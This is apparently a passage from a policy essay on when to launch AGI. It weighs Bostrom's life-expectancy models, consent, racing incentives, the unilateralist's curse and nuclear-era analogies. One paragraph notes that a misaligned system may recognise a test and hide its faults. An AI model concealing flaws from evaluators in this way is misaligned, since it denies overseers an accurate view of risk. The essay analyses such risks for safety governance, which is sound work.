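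Bostrom replied that the simple model shows only the effect on life expectancy, and that calling a 97% risk "acceptable" would be misleading. He also suggested that killing people by lottery may be morally different from allowing technology to progress, even if the numbers are the same, and that some people object to such unequal outcomes. The reader answered that the richer models have the same problem at lower percentages. If the risk starts at 50% and safety work removes 5% of it a year, the best time to launch in the basic timing model is when the risk is still 32%.

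The distinction between killing people and letting them die does limit the comparison. It may excuse a citizen who doesn't campaign against AI, but it does less to excuse a board that votes to launch, because voting is an act and the people who die in a catastrophe would die as a result.

### What people want besides a long life

The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that Bostrom counts people's well-being and mostly ignores their preferences. He guesses that the average person, if asked, would accept less than a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000, but he cites no survey. His objection still points to a gap in Bostrom's argument, since surgeons don't operate on patients who would refuse, even if the operation would raise their life expectancy.

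Jan Kulveit, an AI researcher, made a similar objection to Bostrom, that people want their children to have happy lives and want the world not to end. Bostrom answered that love for children favours waiting while love for ageing parents favours haste, so the two may roughly cancel. He accepted that the wish for humanity to continue needs a separate analysis, which he has not done. He defended his paper as a study of one moral consideration among several and said he would not endorse it as the whole truth.

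Other readers disagreed about how strong that wish is. One pointed to falling birth rates and to a study by Stefan Schubert and colleagues, in which people did not rate human extinction as uniquely bad when asked in the simplest way. Another replied that governments plan decades ahead for climate change and centuries ahead for nuclear waste, and that any politician would call universal infertility a catastrophe even if everyone alive stayed happy. Bostrom countered that governments spend far more on their present citizens than on either problem.

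Even a modest wish to help future generations can change the answer. One reader recalculated the basic model for people willing to give up 10% of their life expectancy for those generations. With q at 20% and a tenth of the remaining risk removed each year, the best delay rose from eight months to 11 years. Those people would still expect to live about 1,000 years. The delay rises this much because waiting longer takes away little of what the living hope to gain but cuts q by about two-thirds.

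### Longer lives without superintelligence

How much people lose by waiting also depends on what ordinary medicine can do in the meantime. If people could expect to live another 200 years without superintelligence, about 0.5% would die each year instead of 2.5%. Bostrom's formula then gives a best delay of more than 15 years, again with q at 20% and a tenth of the risk removed each year.

Bostrom accepts this and models an extreme version, in which death rates fall to their post-launch level as soon as AGI exists, before anyone launches it. If AGI is five years away and the risk starts at 20%, the best pause grows from about nine months to 16. It grows much more if the risk starts higher. He also writes that if people became confident that ageing would slow by 90% within five years, it might make sense to wait 50 years.

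One critic objected that Bostrom models safety progress in great detail but never estimates how likely a longevity breakthrough is. Bostrom responded that progress on longevity has been slow so far, and that AI short of superintelligence might speed it up. Anyone who uses his argument to justify haste needs that estimate, because his main results assume that death rates stay the same.

### Counting future generations

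Bostrom deliberately leaves future generations out of this paper, though his earlier work made them central. In 2003 he argued that even very long delays could be worthwhile if they reduced the risk of extinction. Adding future people to his simple model changes its results substantially.

Suppose that, without a catastrophe, humanity would continue at its present size for another 10,000 years, whether or not anyone builds superintelligence. That adds 10,000 years of future life per person alive today, all of which a catastrophe would destroy. Launching still gains each living person 1,360 years, but the amount at stake rises from 1,400 to 11,400 years. The highest acceptable q is therefore 1,360 divided by 11,400, or about 12%.

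| How long humanity would otherwise continue | Highest acceptable q |
|---|---|
| Until the people alive today have died | 97% |
| Another 1,000 years | 57% |
| Another 10,000 years | 12% |
| Another 100,000 years | 1.3% |
| Another million years | 0.14% |

Many philosophers doubt that possible people should count like this. If a catastrophe prevents people from being born, they never exist to be worse off. Counting them equally can also demand huge sacrifices from the living. Häggström quotes Bostrom's 2013 claim that cutting existential risk by a millionth of a percentage point is worth at least a hundred times as much as a million lives. Häggström had already said he would not want politicians to take this claim literally. A director can take a middle position. If a future year of life counts for one-hundredth of a present one, a million-year future gives a limit of 12% instead of 0.14%.

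The limit also rises if superintelligence would protect later generations from other dangers. Binder's *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* (2021) weighs the risk of deploying superintelligence against threats that superintelligence could help prevent, such as engineered pandemics and nuclear war. Binder was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble for humanity.

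In this kind of model, the best time to launch is when another year of safety progress no longer outweighs another year of exposure to the other threats. Suppose those threats carry a 0.1% chance of extinction each year and aligned superintelligence would end them. If safety work reduces q by a tenth each year, waiting is worthwhile until q falls to about 1%. If q starts at 20%, that takes about 29 years.

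This assumes that nobody else launches during the wait. If a dangerous rival is close behind, launching first can still have the lowest total risk.

### Economic growth against extinction

Some developers promise prosperity rather than very long lives, and prosperity justifies much less risk. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (2024), the economist Charles Jones imagines an AI that makes the economy grow by 10% a year but carries a 1% chance of human extinction each year. Society can switch the AI off at any time and keep the wealth gained so far.

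Jones assumes that people value a year of life at about six times what they consume in a year. A 1% risk of death over a year is then as bad as losing 6% of that year's consumption. This is less than the 10% gain, so society should start using the AI. As people get richer, extra consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. Society should stop using the AI once a year of life is worth ten times a year's consumption, because the risk then cancels out the gain.

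How soon that happens depends on how fast extra consumption loses value. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, society should run the AI for 40 years. Consumption would rise about 55-fold, with about a one-in-three chance of extinction over that period. If well-being instead levels off, so that each doubling adds half as much as the one before, society should stop after four or five years, with a total extinction risk of about 4%. In that case, even unlimited consumption would not justify a single gamble with a q above 14%. If the annual risk were 2% instead of 1%, society should never start under either assumption.

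Bostrom notes that the tolerable risk rises greatly when Jones assumes that AI also reduces deaths. Someone who already has plenty gains little from buying more but can still gain a lot from living longer. A developer who justifies a large q therefore needs evidence that its AGI would extend lives, not only forecasts of economic growth.

### Private gains from a shared risk

The people deciding on a launch may also gain more from it than everyone else. Bostrom mentions glory, profit and influence as personal reasons for speeding up AGI. Häggström believes glory and ambition motivate Amodei more than money. Outsiders can't check this, but a board can ask how its own interests differ from the public's.

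Under the launch-or-wait formula, a company and the public can agree on every probability and still disagree about whether to launch. In the earlier example, q was 20% now, 10% after a delay and 30% for the rival. A company that scored the rival's aligned AGI at 60 out of 100 should launch if the rival had more than a 21% chance of going first. The public may care much less about which company wins. If it scores the rival's aligned AGI at 95, it should want the company to launch only if that chance is above 43%. If the chance is between 21% and 43%, the company would launch but the public would want it to wait.

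Better safety methods don't necessarily remove this conflict. Binder finds that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept larger risks than would be rational for humanity, and warns that spreading safety techniques may therefore not always reduce existential risk. For example, if a safety method cut q from 40% to 20%, a company might launch a system it would otherwise have held back.

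### Consent

A surgeon needs the patient's permission, but a developer that launches AGI puts about eight billion people at risk without asking them. Häggström thinks Bostrom's failure to mention consent suggests a "shockingly elitist mindset". Häggström accepts that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, so he asks for informed consent from a solid majority of the world's population.

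In reply to a similar criticism, Bostrom said that people can study the consequences of a choice without settling who should make it. A doctor may explain the odds and still leave the decision to the patient. Bostrom also expects the real decision to come from a process that is neither morally ideal nor fully legitimate. This is a reasonable defence of his paper, but a board that makes the decision can't use it.

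One objection to Häggström's demand is that delay also harms people who did not agree to it. At 170,000 deaths a day, a six-month delay could result in up to 31 million deaths if aligned superintelligence would have prevented nearly all of them. But in ordinary ethics, failing to rescue someone is different from exposing them to a new danger. A hospital can't test a dangerous drug on unwilling patients, even if it expects the results to save more people than the drug kills.

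A developer might also argue that if a rival is going to launch anyway, refusing consent won't keep anyone safe. If that is true, people should get to choose between the two launches, and they need honest estimates of both risks. The developer can't assume which launch they would choose, particularly as its own launch might cause the rival to hurry.

No institution can hold a worldwide vote. Governments already allow activities that put people at risk, such as nuclear power, through laws and regulators that citizens can challenge. A developer could at least publish its estimate of q and ask an elected government for permission. That would still leave out people in other countries, who face the same risk, and children too young to vote, who have the most years to lose.

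### What polls can establish

Polls offer some evidence of what people would agree to. For several years, Pew Research Center surveys have found that more Americans are mainly concerned than mainly excited about the growing use of AI.

Americans are only about 4% of the people at risk, and opinion about AI differs elsewhere. People in much of Asia tend to be more positive about it than people in Europe and North America.

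These results make it hard for an American developer to claim that the public has accepted the gamble. But they don't show what risk people would accept. Someone concerned about AI may be thinking of jobs, and someone who fears for human survival may put the chance of extinction at 1% or at 50%. A board also can't learn from polls how large q is, because most respondents have no special knowledge of it.

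A more useful poll would give people a range for q, the likely benefits and who would receive them, the effect of a delay, and the chance that a rival launches first. Pollsters could vary the numbers between groups to find out where support for launching disappears. They would also have to ask people in many countries, and separate the answers of the old and the young, since their interests differ. Even then, a 60% majority in favour of launching would leave more than three billion people facing a risk they had not accepted.

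## Checking the judgement for overconfidence

The people who estimate the rival's speed, the value of waiting and q have often spent years building the system and distrusting their competitors. Even when they are honest and careful, several common errors make launching look better than it is.

### Believing that one is the safer developer

A careful developer has a reason to race that a reckless one lacks. If it thinks a rival's launch is more likely to end in catastrophe than its own, launching first seems to make the world safer. Tan calls this extra incentive the "saviour premium". In the notation used here:

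Saviour premium = D × (rival's q − own q)

If D is 100 and a developer puts its own q at 20% and its rival's at 25%, the premium is 5. If the rival believes the reverse, it has the same added reason to race, though at most one of them can be right. If D is 2,000, as in the earliest example, the same five-point difference makes the premium 100, which equals the whole gain from winning with an aligned AGI.

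The premium can outweigh every other consideration. Suppose launching costs 10, the developer's AGI has an 80% chance of being aligned, and coming second is worth nothing. In Tan's model, a developer that thinks its rival is equally safe launches once an aligned AGI would be worth 12.5 to it. If it believes it is five percentage points safer than its rival and D is 100, that threshold falls to 6.25. If D is 200, it launches even if an aligned AGI would be worth nothing to it, purely to stop the rival.

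Tan finds this reasoning in the public statements of Dario Amodei, Elon Musk and Sam Altman. Musk founded xAI to counter competitors he considered misaligned, and Altman has argued that only a democratic, American-led AGI can protect against authoritarian ones. Amodei is a debatable example because he has said he opposes such a rush.

The belief can be true, because some developers do invest more in safety. But the comparison depends on each developer's q at launch, which racing can raise. A developer whose q would be 20% after its planned tests might have a q of 28% if it skips them to get ahead. If its rival's q is 25%, the developer's premium is then −3 percentage points, which makes it the more dangerous of the two.

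One sign of this error is that the estimated safety advantage stays the same after the developer has a serious incident. Another is ignoring the rival's unpublished safety work. Commercial interest is also a reason for suspicion. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, accepts that Amodei believes what he writes about the dangers, but observes that he is "not worried enough to delay going public" and that his proposals would all benefit Anthropic.

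### When the most optimistic developer decides

Developers can launch too often even if none of them is biased or selfish. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) explain in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* that when any one of several actors can take a step that affects everyone, the one with the most favourable estimate decides for all of them, so their errors don't cancel out.

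If N actors each have an independent probability p of wrongly approving a harmful launch, the chance that at least one launches is 1 − (1 − p)^N. When p is 10%, that chance is 41% with five actors and 65% with ten.

Auctions have a similar problem, which economists call the winner's curse. The highest bidder wins, and the highest of many guesses about an object's value is probably too high. Adding more bidders makes the average guess more accurate but pushes the highest one further above the true value. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who imported a dozen or two rabbits into Australia in 1859 because he thought they could do little harm. Many other people could have done the same, and any one of them underestimating the harm would have been enough to introduce the rabbits.

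Tan treats the saviour premium as a form of this curse, but the two have different causes, and a developer can suffer from both at once. The premium comes from believing that it matters who launches, whereas the curse arises even if everyone agrees that it doesn't.

The 41% figure also holds only if AI developers err independently, but they read the same research and hire each other's staff. If all five always made the same mistakes, the chance of a harmful launch would be only 10%, but five approvals would be no better evidence than one.

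Bostrom and colleagues suggest several remedies for the unilateralist's curse, including sharing evidence and reasoning. Rivals may refuse to share, though, and people often still disagree afterwards. Actors can also correct for the curse on their own, by asking how good the launch would look if everyone else had judged it a mistake.

Suppose a launch is equally likely to be good or harmful, and each developer approves 60% of good launches and 10% of harmful ones. A developer that judges the launch to be good has an 86% chance of being right. If four others could have launched but decided not to after assessing the risk independently, that chance falls to 19%. A developer can make this correction without talking to anyone. It should do so only if the others held back because of the risk, since a rival that isn't ready to launch provides no evidence that the launch is harmful.

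The remaining remedy is to let the group decide. If the five actors in the first example took a majority vote, the chance of wrongly approving a harmful launch would fall from 41% to under 1%. American microbiologists similarly agreed in 1974 to stop research on recombinant DNA until they could discuss its safety together. The moratorium held until a conference at Asilomar, California, produced guidelines in February 1975. Obeying national law can also work when all the actors are in one country, but if they are in different countries, the most permissive government decides.

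Bostrom and colleagues point out that a vote among those able to act may be skewed, because people who thought the idea was bad may never have acquired the means to carry it out. This applies strongly to AGI, since the organisations closest to launching it are ones that decided it was worth building. Bostrom and colleagues also raise the alternative of a vote that includes the people affected.

Deferring to the group can also block good acts. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was, although most people with access to them would presumably have voted against the leak. In the example above, at least one of five developers would approve a good launch 99% of the time, but a majority would do so only 68% of the time. *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good* goes further and defends acting alone. *Rational Unilateralists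 Aren't So Cursed* argues more narrowly that the curse affects fewer groups than people think, because actors who know they are fallible behave more cautiously.

Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember successful mavericks more readily than harmful ones. They also say that if past societies were too deferential, the unilateralist's curse may have usefully offset that deference. For AGI, another reply is option value, since a group that wrongly blocks a launch can usually vote again.

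### The German atomic bomb

People can also keep fearing a rival after the evidence for the threat has gone. In June 1942 the physicist Arthur Compton, who led the Manhattan Project's laboratory in Chicago, warned that if the Germans knew what the Americans knew, "they should be dropping fission bombs on us in 1943". The historian Wellerstein (2015), in *When did the Allies know there wasn't a German bomb?*, notes that Compton had no access to intelligence about the German programme. Compton assumed that German scientists were as capable as American ones and might have started earlier. His fear seems genuine, but it also helped his case for speeding up the project.

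That same month, Hitler decided against a crash programme, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Why policy makers should beware claims of new 'arms races'* (2022). His advisers thought a bomb would take three to four years, too long to affect the war. The Germans also misjudged their rivals. *Bomb Apologetics* (Bernstein and Cassidy, 1995) describes ten German physicists, interned in England, who believed they were far ahead of the Allies until they heard about the bombing of Hiroshima.

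By the end of 1943 British intelligence, which had a spy in German scientific publishing, had concluded that the German nuclear programme was making no real progress. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, agreed that a German bomb was unlikely. But in January 1944 he insisted that the remaining suspicious reports "must be explained away" before the Allies could disregard the threat. That standard was almost impossible to meet, because nobody can prove that a hidden programme doesn't exist. In November 1944 Samuel Goudsmit, the scientific head of the mission that searched captured German laboratories, concluded that Germany had no bomb and was unlikely to get one soon. Groves was not fully convinced until the following spring.

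The physicist Joseph Rotblat was the only scientist to leave the Manhattan Project once the German threat had gone. In *Rotblat Account*, he recalls that his colleagues most often stayed out of scientific curiosity. Others hoped to save American lives in the war with Japan, or feared for their careers. Security officials forbade him to discuss his reasons for leaving, so his colleagues couldn't consider them. The project had begun as protection against a German bomb, but the United States used the weapons it produced on Japan, which had no atomic bomb.

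Starting the project was reasonable given what its scientists knew in 1942, and even the Bulletin's sceptical article agrees. The mistake came later, when the original reason disappeared and the project continued for new reasons without a fresh decision. The article also argues that the Soviet Union could not have built its own bomb so quickly without stealing American secrets. If so, the American race against a rival that wasn't really competing helped the Soviet Union get the bomb sooner.

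### The missile gap

Fifteen years after Compton's warning, the United States again feared that it was losing a race. In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and within weeks it launched the first artificial satellite. American officials feared a "missile gap" that would let Moscow blackmail the West or strike first. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, encouraged this fear by announcing in February 1959 that mass production of ICBMs had begun. *Closing the Missile Gap*, an internal CIA history by Parkinson and Potter, records that the agency's analysts accepted his claim as fact.

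The table compares the launcher numbers that American intelligence agencies forecast in an estimate issued in February 1960 with the numbers they later established.

| Date | Actual number | Agencies' forecast | Air Force's forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-1960 | 4 | 35 | 35 |
| Mid-1961 | 4 | 140–200 | 185 |
| Mid-1962 | 38 | 250–350 | 385 |
| Mid-1963 | 91 | 350–450 | 640 |

The agencies based the range on what one or two factories could produce. They didn't know that the Soviet leaders had decided to deploy very few of their cumbersome first missiles, and continued testing seemed to suggest that they would deploy many. But the slow pace of the tests was a clue. A panel of experts had expected 20 to 30 Soviet tests between November 1958 and July 1959, but by August there had been only 15. The panel concluded that this was not a crash programme. The agencies accepted this but still overestimated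 the force many times over. When the CIA's director, Allen Dulles, explained the new estimate to senators in January 1960, he faced hostile questions about why the method of measuring the threat had changed.

In late 1961, better intelligence, including photographs, dispelled the supposed Soviet lead in missiles. A September memorandum in the State Department's records shows that estimates of Soviet launchers for the middle of that year had ranged from "a few" to 125. The agencies then cut their figure to between 10 and 25, in an estimate published in the State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). Air Force intelligence dissented and kept its figure at about 50. Ellsberg, who had worked on nuclear strategy at RAND, later wrote that the United States had about 40 ICBMs at the time, ten times as many as the Soviet Union.

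The forecasts improved with better evidence. The September estimate predicted 75 to 125 launchers by mid-1963, while the Air Force predicted about 250. The actual number was 91. But the correction did not undo the American build-up. The Bulletin's article argues that this build-up hastened a world where a president has only minutes to respond to a warning of attack. The CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) accepts that the agencies' estimates contributed to the scare but denies that they caused it. It blames the impression that the Soviet successes of 1957 made on everyone involved.

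Two mistaken races don't show that most feared races are imaginary. American officials also made the opposite mistake when they expected the Soviet Union to take much longer to build an atomic bomb than it did. The two cases are more useful as examples of how to check whether a rival is racing. In both, evidence that a crash programme should have produced was missing, namely factories in Germany and missile tests in the Soviet Union.

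An adviser who suspects a rival of sprinting towards AGI can list in advance the signs a sprint should produce, such as large orders for chips and electricity or leading researchers who suddenly stop publishing, and then count how many appear. This will be harder than counting missiles, because a satellite can't photograph a model's abilities. The engineer Missy Cummings, cited in the Bulletin's article, warns that AI advances are also relatively easy to fake. A boast like Khrushchev's could therefore be even more effective today.

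### The chance of igniting the atmosphere

The Manhattan Project's scientists also had to consider whether an atomic explosion might make the nitrogen in the air fuse and start a chain reaction that burned the whole atmosphere. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed the Los Alamos laboratory, travelled to Compton's holiday home in Michigan to discuss this. Physics Today reports that the physicist Hans Bethe had estimated that the first bomb would not create enough heat or pressure to start the reaction. But nobody had measured the relevant reaction rates, and Compton later recalled that he and Oppenheimer decided they needed more experiments.

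A fuller analysis by Emil Konopinski and colleagues compared the energy that fusion would release in the heated air with the energy the air would lose as radiation. The reaction could spread only if it released more energy than the air lost, and they found that the losses would be greater. The safety margin shrank at extreme temperatures, but only bombs far larger than those then under consideration could reach them. In an article that the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* reposted in 2020, Bethe wrote that even inside the sun, the reaction between protons and carbon is so slow that it would take several million years to use up the carbon. He added that conditions around a bomb would be even less favourable.

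The popular story is less reliable. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported, after interviewing Compton, that he had set a limit on the acceptable chance of destroying the world and that the calculated chance was slightly below it. Nautilus gives the limit as three in a million, but Scientific American's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* gives it as one in three million, which is nine times lower.

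The physicist Kent (2003), in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, found no such probability in Konopinski's analysis and no basis for calculating one. Bethe told him through an intermediary that Compton had made the number up. Bethe also wrote in a published letter, quoted in Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon*, that ignition "is not a matter of probabilities; it is simply impossible". Kent still thinks Compton probably gave Buck the number, because Compton never corrected her account.

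If he did, the number is far below the risks that AI developers discuss. A q of 10% is more than 30,000 times as high as three in a million. Buck also quoted Compton as saying it would be "better to accept the slavery of the Nazis" than to risk ending humanity. Compton had expected German atomic bombs within a year, yet he still considered extinction worse than defeat. But he was speaking 14 years after the war, and people often remember their past decisions as more principled than they were.

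AGI developers can't rule out disaster as confidently as physicists ruled out igniting the atmosphere. The physicists had a well-tested theory that let them calculate the energy balance, and they could check their reasoning against the stars. No theory predicts how a new AGI will behave, and there are no earlier examples in nature to check against. A misaligned system may also recognise a test and hide its faults. Developers therefore shouldn't expect one good calculation to reduce q to almost nothing. Their position is more like that of the physicists earlier in the bomb project, when Bethe's estimates were encouraging but the measurements hadn't been made.

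Kent mainly discusses a later case in which physicists did misjudge what counts as reassuring. Before Brookhaven National Laboratory started a new particle collider, some people feared that it might create "strangelets", hypothetical particles that could convert the whole Earth into strange matter. One group of physicists used the Moon's long survival to calculate an upper limit on the risk. Under some of their assumptions the limit was as high as about one in 10,000, yet their first draft called this "a comfortable margin of error". In a world of six billion people, a risk that high would mean an expected 600,000 deaths.

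The group withdrew the reassurance after Kent criticised it, though they still found the theoretical arguments for safety convincing. By then, as Kent understood it, the US government had approved the experiments partly on the basis of the first version. He knew of no attempt to get them reapproved.

Kent's own limit on the risk of a global catastrophe is about one in a million billion per year, which he derives from policy on radiation hazards. No developer could show that an AGI meets it, and he didn't devise it for a race in which waiting is also dangerous. His procedural advice is easier to apply. He says institutions should agree on the acceptable risk before they propose an experiment, do the safety research well in advance, and include experts who have no stake in the result.

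### Checks an organisation can run

A board that asks outsiders to compare its company's q with a rival's should, if possible, remove the companies' names from the safety evidence. If D is 2,000 and the outsiders find a safety advantage of one percentage point instead of the five the developer claimed, the saviour premium falls from 100 to 20.

The outsiders must be independent for this to help. Karpf doubts that evaluators embedded in AI companies would be independent, because they would lack the government authority that bank supervisors, the usual model, have. An evaluator who earns a fifth as much as the company's staff may also end up applying for a job there. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) makes the related criticism that AI safety uses engineering terms such as "safety case" and "red-teaming" (deliberate attempts to make a system fail) without the rigour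 they originally implied. A board should therefore ask who pays the evaluators, who can dismiss them, and whether they can publish without the company's permission.

An easier check is for the directors to swap the names in the case for launching and read it as if the rival had written it about them. If it is just as convincing, it doesn't show which of the two should launch.

The board should also write down in advance what would change its decision. Besides a maximum q, the document could list the test results that would stop the launch and the evidence that would show the rival isn't close. The argument about the rival should expire on a set date unless someone produces new evidence. If the rival turns out to be far behind and the launch team offers another reason to continue, the board should treat this as a new proposal and vote again. The Manhattan Project's leaders had no such rule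 when the German threat disappeared.

Finally, the organisation should record disagreements as numbers and score them later. The intelligence agencies printed the Air Force's dissenting forecasts, so anyone can now see that they were further from the truth than the majority's. The Army and Navy preferred the low end of the range, which was closer, but even that figure of 140 launchers was 35 times the real number for mid-1961. A company can keep the same kind of record of its staff's predictions about rivals' release dates and its own models' failures, and give less weight to people who repeatedly overestimate the competition. It should also let departing staff tell their colleagues why they are leaving, which Rotblat could not do.

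## Estimating how much safety work the race removes

The launch-or-wait calculation takes today's q as given, but part of q comes from the race itself. For the developer whose q rises from 20% to 28% if it skips its planned tests to get ahead, the race adds eight percentage points.

A safety team can estimate this for its own company by writing two schedules, one for a world without rivals and one the company intends to follow, and estimating q at the end of each. It should try to do the same for the rival. If the rival's q is 30% partly because the rival is hurrying too, the company's conduct can raise or lower it.

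### A model of teams that trade safety for speed

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this effect. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, with every value equally likely. It then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its safety level. The team with the highest score launches its AI, which succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster, so q is 1 minus the winner's safety level.

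µ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. A team that drops all its precautions can make up for the largest possible difference in skill if µ is 1, but only a quarter of it if µ is 4.

Unlike a neutral observer, teams also care who wins. Armstrong and colleagues call this enmity, e. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and another team's success at 1 − e. With an enmity of 0 it doesn't mind who succeeds, and at 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. The score for the rival's aligned AGI expresses the same thing, so 60 out of 100 is an enmity of 0.4.

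The last step is to find the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own. Suppose two teams know nobody's capability, including their own, µ and e both equal 1, and both teams start at 80% safety. If one team cuts its safety by one percentage point, its chance of winning rises from 50% to 51%. That extra point adds about 0.8 points to its chance of launching a successful AI, because its AI would succeed about 80% of the time. The cut also takes away half a point, because its AI is now one point more dangerous in the half of cases where it would have won anyway. Since the team places no value on the rival's success, it gains overall by cutting safety, and the rival has the same incentive.

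The teams stop at 50% safety, where the gain and the loss are both half a point. The chance of disaster is now 50%, and each team still has an even chance of winning, as it did when both were careful.

With five teams, each wins only a fifth of the time, so when one team cuts its safety by one point, the chance of disaster rises by only a fifth of a point. The teams keep cutting until safety reaches 20%, and the chance of disaster is 80%. In general, for n teams without information, the safety level s is µ/(e × n), capped at 1.

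### What makes the race more dangerous

The table applies the formulas in *Racing to the Precipice* to other cases. It gives the chance of disaster when teams know nothing about any team's capabilities, when each team knows only its own, and when each knows every team's.

| Importance of skill (µ) and enmity (e) | Teams | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|
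| µ = 1, e = 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| µ = 1, e = 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| µ = 1, e = 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| µ = 1, e = 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| µ = 4, e = 1 | 2 | 0% | 8% | 23% |
| µ = 4, e = 1 | 5 | 20% | 33% | 45% |

Lower enmity always reduces the chance of disaster, and so does a technology in which skill counts for more than corner-cutting. Extra teams usually increase it, except when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one. With an enmity of 0.5 and a µ of 5, going from two teams to five cuts the chance of disaster from 3% to about 1%.

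A team that learns it is weak knows it will probably lose, so it gives up little by taking more risk. With two teams and µ and e both set to 1, a team with a capability of 0.8 chooses 40% safety and a team with a capability of 0.2 chooses 10%.

When competitors can see each other's capability, the danger comes from close races. Suppose the leader is 0.3 ahead and enmity is 1. If the leader chose 50% safety, the follower could win by choosing just under 20%, and it would prefer that chance of its own success to the leader's victory, which it values at nothing. The leader can therefore choose at most 30% safety before the follower finds it worth competing. If enmity is 0.5, the limit rises to 60%. The follower could then win only with a safety level below 30%, and letting the leader launch is worth just as much to it (0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3).

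So the most safety a leader can choose without being overtaken is its lead divided by the enmity. Amodei's claim that democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead matches an enmity of 1. If the rival minds losing less than that, the leader can slow down by more than its lead.

### How far the assumptions hold

In this model, any increase in safety reduces speed, an assumption that later work often keeps. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* treats safety as reducing capability and gives governments only two choices, a complete pause or a race at 85% safety. Some safety work does involve this tradeoff. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reports that the company's new monitoring has a computing overhead of about 20%.

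Other safety work pays for itself. Training from human feedback made chatbots follow instructions, which is much of what customers were buying. Carelessness can also slow a developer down. OpenAI, for example, has twice paused some of its work this year after things went wrong. A race gives a developer no reason to cut safety work that pays for itself. The developer is more likely to cut work that customers never see, such as looking for hidden goals, restricting internal use or waiting for an outside review, and that is the work that bears most directly on q.

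The model also treats disaster as certain if a team takes no precautions, which gives every team a strong reason to take some. Suppose instead that q is 40% with no safety work and 5% with all of it. Take two uninformed teams again, with µ at 1. If each scores the other's aligned AGI at 60 out of 100, both drop all their safety work and q is 40%. If each scores it at 80, they keep about four-fifths of the work and q is about 12%. Because a modest change in how much the teams dislike losing changes q this much, the table's percentages aren't reliable as forecasts. The example also shows that a less dangerous technology can lead developers to take fewer precautions.

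The final assumption is that only the winner's safety affects the chance of disaster. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) relaxes this, since a team that eventually loses may also run dangerous tests. Each team then bears the full burden of its own precautions but controls only part of the risk. In the first two-team example, if the loser's precautions affect the risk as much as the winner's, both teams choose 25% safety instead of 50%, and the chance of disaster rises to 75%. This version fits AGI better if internal use is dangerous, because a developer in second place also uses its models internally.

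### Information in a race that luck can decide

Emery-Xu and colleagues also drop the assumption that the highest score always wins. In their model of two states, a parameter called decisiveness sets how much a lead raises a state's chance of winning. A state whose score is 0.1 higher wins about 52% of the time if decisiveness is 1, 65% if it is 6 and more than 99% if it is 50. Cutting corners on safety helps a state less when the outcome depends mostly on luck, so more decisive races are usually more dangerous.

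Decisiveness also changes the effect of knowing a rival's capability. Two states that know each other's capability may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut safety sharply. Emery-Xu and colleagues find that, on balance, open information is safer than secrecy until decisiveness is very high, above about 6 in their main illustration. It is never more dangerous for states to know no one's capability, including their own, than for each to know only its own.

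They illustrate this with four cases. Sputnik publicly revealed that the race was close, and the United States rushed to launch its own satellite within four months. South Africa built six nuclear weapons in secret without provoking a race. The missile gap is their example of a state racing because it wrongly believes it is far behind a secretive rival. Most countries without nuclear weapons know that they are far behind and don't try to catch up. There is only one case for each combination of a wide or narrow gap and open or secret capabilities, so the cases can't test the theory.

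The history of the atomic bomb suggests how to recognise a decisive race. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium a bomb would need ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and physicists in several countries were still publishing important results. By 1942 the Americans could forecast their progress much better, and were spending heavily and working in secret. AI developers can increasingly predict what more computing power will bring, and compounding progress makes a small lead worth more. The race to AGI may therefore be growing more decisive. If so, Kreps's hope that transparency would calm the race is more plausible now than near the end, unless one side is clearly ahead.

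Even a clear lead may not make a race safe if the laggard is hostile. *Safety Not Guaranteed* models competition between great powers. In that model, a laggard that is only moderately hostile, or not very capable, uses a risky technology only if it catches up. But Emery-Xu and colleagues cite a related finding that a wider gap between competitors lowers the risk when enmity is low and raises it when enmity is high.

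A rival can also learn about a laboratory's progress from a safety warning. *When Safety Warnings Accelerate Rivals* (Ding, 2026) models a laboratory that discovers a dangerous capability and can warn the people who would defend against it. The rival knows that advanced laboratories find such dangers more often, so it may speed up after a warning, even if the warning contains nothing about the laboratory's wider progress. Advanced laboratories have the most to lose from this reaction and stay silent more often.

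Paying laboratories to report can therefore backfire. Over much of the range that Ding studies, doubling what a laboratory gains from a warning doubles both the number of warnings and the chance that each one makes the rival accelerate, so acceleration becomes four times as common. But if a laboratory's only reward is a lower risk of an accident that would harm it too, it will warn only when the warning reduces that risk more than the rival's acceleration raises it, so its warnings make everyone safer.

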